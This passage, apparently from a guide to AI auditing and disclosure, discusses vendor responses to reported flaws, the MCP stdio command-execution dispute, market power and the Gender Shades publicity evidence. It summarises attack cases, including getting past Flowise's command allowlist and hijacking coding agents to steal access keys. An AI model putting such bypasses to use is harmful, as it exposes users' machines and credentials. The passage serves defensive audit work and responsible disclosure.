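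Some users of an open model will keep running an older version, so an auditor who publishes a working attack on it will always expose somebody. It is safer to publish the failure rate and the protective steps, and share the attack itself only with people who need it for testing.

### When the company says no

Companies give different reasons for not fixing a flaw, and the best response depends on the reason.

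| Reply | Next step | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is intended | Propose a safer default instead of reporting a bug | An outsider can cause harm through the product as sold, without breaking in first |
| It is another party's job | Write to both parties together and ask each which remedies it controls | A change to this company's component lowers the failure rate |
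| The fix costs too much | Ask what makes it expensive, and request a cheaper partial remedy | The failures prevented and the legitimate uses harmed, across all affected products |
| Silence | Try another team or a coordinator, warn the parties that can act now, and set a date for publication | Proof that the company received the report, and a case that it can reproduce within minutes |

#### Intended behaviour: the MCP dispute

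The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that Anthropic created in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. In one type of connection, called stdio, an application runs a command from its settings to start a tool as a program on the same computer.

In 2026 the security company OX reported that MCP's official software kits run whatever command they receive. An outsider who can change the settings of an application built with them may therefore be able to run any program on the application's machine. OX's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* describes how its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol, but Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected".

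According to OX, Anthropic explained that running a command is an explicit part of how stdio works, that the design is a secure default, and that developers are responsible for checking the commands. This argument is reasonable, since stdio exists to start programs and only the application's developer knows where a command came from. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* warns that stdio "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious tool can already run any code once someone has started it. That warning is mainly about a tool and an application attacking each other, which isn't quite the situation OX described. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* comes closer, because it says applications that offer one-click installation of a tool must show the user the exact command and get their approval.

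Software maintainers often have good reason to give this reply. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports* describes reports that assume an earlier, unrelated break-in, or that rely on calling an internal function directly, which bypasses the checks around it. To answer the reply, a reporter has to show a path to the harm that starts with something an outsider can do.

OX's strongest evidence of this kind comes from Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the maker of a tool for running agents more safely, Flowise allowed only certain commands and removed special characters. This was what Anthropic expected of developers, but OX got past it in one step by using an option of a permitted command. OX also found 915 copies of another tool, LangFlow, on the public internet, but this is weaker evidence because LangFlow's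 designers intended it to be run locally.

The Flowise case also counts against one of OX's proposals, a list of permitted commands built into the kits, because the same trick might get past that list. OX's proposed "dangerous mode" looks more promising. Developers would have to switch it on before an application could build commands from changeable input. This would protect developers who had never thought about the problem and still let the others do what they do now.

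Anthropic did respond in part, by adding advice to its security documentation to use stdio connections with caution. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed* notes that Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so Anthropic may no longer be the only party to persuade. A reporter could propose the "dangerous mode" as a change to the standard to the project's security group, which reviews proposals. The reporter would then only have to argue that the new default is better, and would not need anyone to admit that the old one is a flaw.

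#### Another party's job

The companies in the MCP dispute also shifted responsibility to one another. Anthropic pointed to the developers who use its kits. LangChain, which makes a framework for AI applications, pointed to the developers who build those applications. The makers of FastMCP, another framework, pointed back to the MCP specification, and the makers of the coding tool Cursor pointed to the user, who has to accept any change to the settings.

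Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) reports that many AI vendors considered themselves responsible for the security of the model but not for prompt injection or browser flaws. Each may be right about its own component. An auditor can avoid arguing over fault by asking each vendor whether a particular change on its side would make the harm rarer. A swap test can answer that, and the answer can be yes for two companies at once.

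OX did send the downstream companies more than 30 reports. At publication, it listed three of ten affected products as patched. Fixing products one at a time protects some users soon, but it doesn't protect users of products that nobody has tested.

#### Cost and silence

A company that objects to the drawbacks of a fix has usually accepted that the flaw is real and that it could act, so the remaining disagreement is about whether those drawbacks are too large. If the retailer thinks 600 late refunds a month is too many, the auditor can suggest dropping the filter and keeping human approval, which let through only 4 of the 400 original attachments. If a developer says retraining is too expensive, the auditor can ask it to warn integrators and publish the failure rate, which costs much less.

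Silence is harder to interpret, because the company may have no working contact, may disagree or may be busy with a fix. Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at more than a third of AI vendors. They also describe a case in which other researchers reported that hidden characters could fool several commercial language models. Those researchers received little response, and most of the providers made no fix at the time.

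A company can also respond to the person who reported a flaw without telling anyone else. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion column, describes how researchers hijacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub to steal access keys. The companies paid them $100, $1,337 and $500, but none published a security advisory. An auditor should ask when the company will tell its customers, and should contact the most exposed customers if the company does not plan to.

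### How market power affects whether a company acts

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman et al., 2025) argues that a remedy requires someone who can carry it out, and that the parties whose cooperation it needs must agree to it or face enough pressure to go along. An auditor's tests can help with the first requirement, but cooperation depends largely on how much each party relies on the others.

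Their example is an imaginary hospital that uses one company's AI to predict sepsis and another's to turn doctors' speech into text. An update makes the speech software worse at a few medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The errors enter patients' records, the sepsis predictions get worse, and several hospitals drop the sepsis company, which did nothing wrong. Hopkins and colleagues compare three markets:

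- **One company supplies the whole system, in competition with a few similar companies.** It can trace the fault with its own tests and repair it. But the hospital can't easily replace one part or move to another system, so the company can fix the fault when it suits its own plans.
- **One company supplies all the AI models, but the patient-record system is independent.** The record company can see when a model's output changes and can warn the hospital. The hospital has nowhere else to go for a model, so a repair may depend on regulation or on complaints from many customers.
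- **Many small companies compete.** The hospital can switch its sepsis supplier tomorrow, and suppliers want to keep it happy. But nobody may know that the speech software caused the problem, and the new sepsis model may rely on the same software.

So the hospital has the most bargaining power in a competitive market, but that is also where it is hardest to tell which supplier is responsible for a fault. Where one company controls everything, the fault is easier to trace but the hospital has less power to demand a repair. The analysis is conceptual, with no interviews or field data, and real markets mix all three types. Still, it suggests that identifying the faulty component may be enough in a competitive market, because customers can then demand the repair themselves. In a concentrated market, the supplier may already know about the fault, and the auditor needs to give it a reason to act.

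The MCP dispute resembles the concentrated markets. OpenAI, Google and most major AI coding tools have adopted the standard, so a developer who dislikes its defaults can't easily move to another.

### Does publicity work?

The best-known evidence on publicity comes from facial analysis. In May 2017, Gender Shades tested how accurately software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, classified people in photographs as male or female. In December, the researchers sent the companies the results in a paper that named none of them. They published the results with the companies' names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test that August and added two more companies.

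The gap in the table is the difference between the software's highest and lowest error rates among the groups. In August 2018, all five companies' software did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in Gender Shades? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
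| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released much better versions within seven months. Overall accuracy rose even as the gaps shrank. The two unnamed companies' systems performed much as the named companies' had a year earlier.

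This fits the idea that publicity worked, but it doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they might have improved just as quickly from a worse starting point. The researchers didn't choose the named companies at random, and those companies may already have been planning updates. Kairos knew about the study and responded to it publicly, so it was under some pressure too. The named companies also received their results before publication, and knowing about the flaw may have been enough to make some of them fix it. A stronger study would test every company at the start, tell each one its results privately, and then publicly name a random half.

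Later evidence supports the case for publicity but also shows its limits. Amazon also released an updated version after a public audit named it. *Saving Face* (2020) examined several tasks that such software performs and found that Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps in guessing gender, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. The paper suggests that outside audits may push companies to fix only what the auditors measured. NIST, the US standards institute, tested 189 algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones.

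An auditor can reduce this problem by saying in advance that the retest will include related tasks, without saying which.

### Choosing how to apply pressure

| Pressure | When it works best | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| A date for publication | The company cares about its reputation and can fix the flaw by then | Attackers may learn about the flaw, and the company may fix only what the auditor tested |
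| Purchasing terms | The buyer is large, or several buyers act together | The buyer may have to wait for renewal and pay more, and other customers may stay exposed |
| A regulator | Customers can't switch, or the harm falls on people who aren't customers | The process can be slow, and the duty may fall on a party that can't make the repair |

Publication is the only one of the three that an auditor can start alone. OX gave Anthropic about three months and said it intended to publish, and Anthropic raised no objection. Publication brought press coverage, but Anthropic had already made its decision, and developers who depended on MCP had few alternatives. The face-analysis companies, by contrast, appeared in the same table as their competitors.

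A single deadline also works poorly for AI flaws, because one party may need a day and another several months. An auditor can instead publish in stages. Once deployers have had time to act, a first notice can describe the failure and what they should do about it. A later notice can describe the developer's progress. The auditor can withhold the text of a working attack for as long as publishing it would mostly help attackers.

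Purchasing terms can secure things that publicity can't, such as a retest after every update. The retailer could make renewal depend on the refund agent passing a retest with agreed limits on fraudulent payments and late refunds. Several small buyers could ask for the same test together, which would give them more bargaining power and save the supplier from running a different one for each customer. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that licensing or public procurement requirements could spread such terms, because a supplier would have to meet them to enter the market.

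Regulators matter most where customers have no power, since even a dominant company has to comply with a lawful order. But orders, injunctions and damages affect some companies in a supply chain more than others, and a large developer can absorb a penalty that would close a small integrator. Rules can also hold the wrong company responsible, as New York's hiring law did when it made employers answer for tools that only vendors could correct. An auditor who complains to a regulator should therefore name the broken rule, the change that would reduce the harm, and the company able to make that change.
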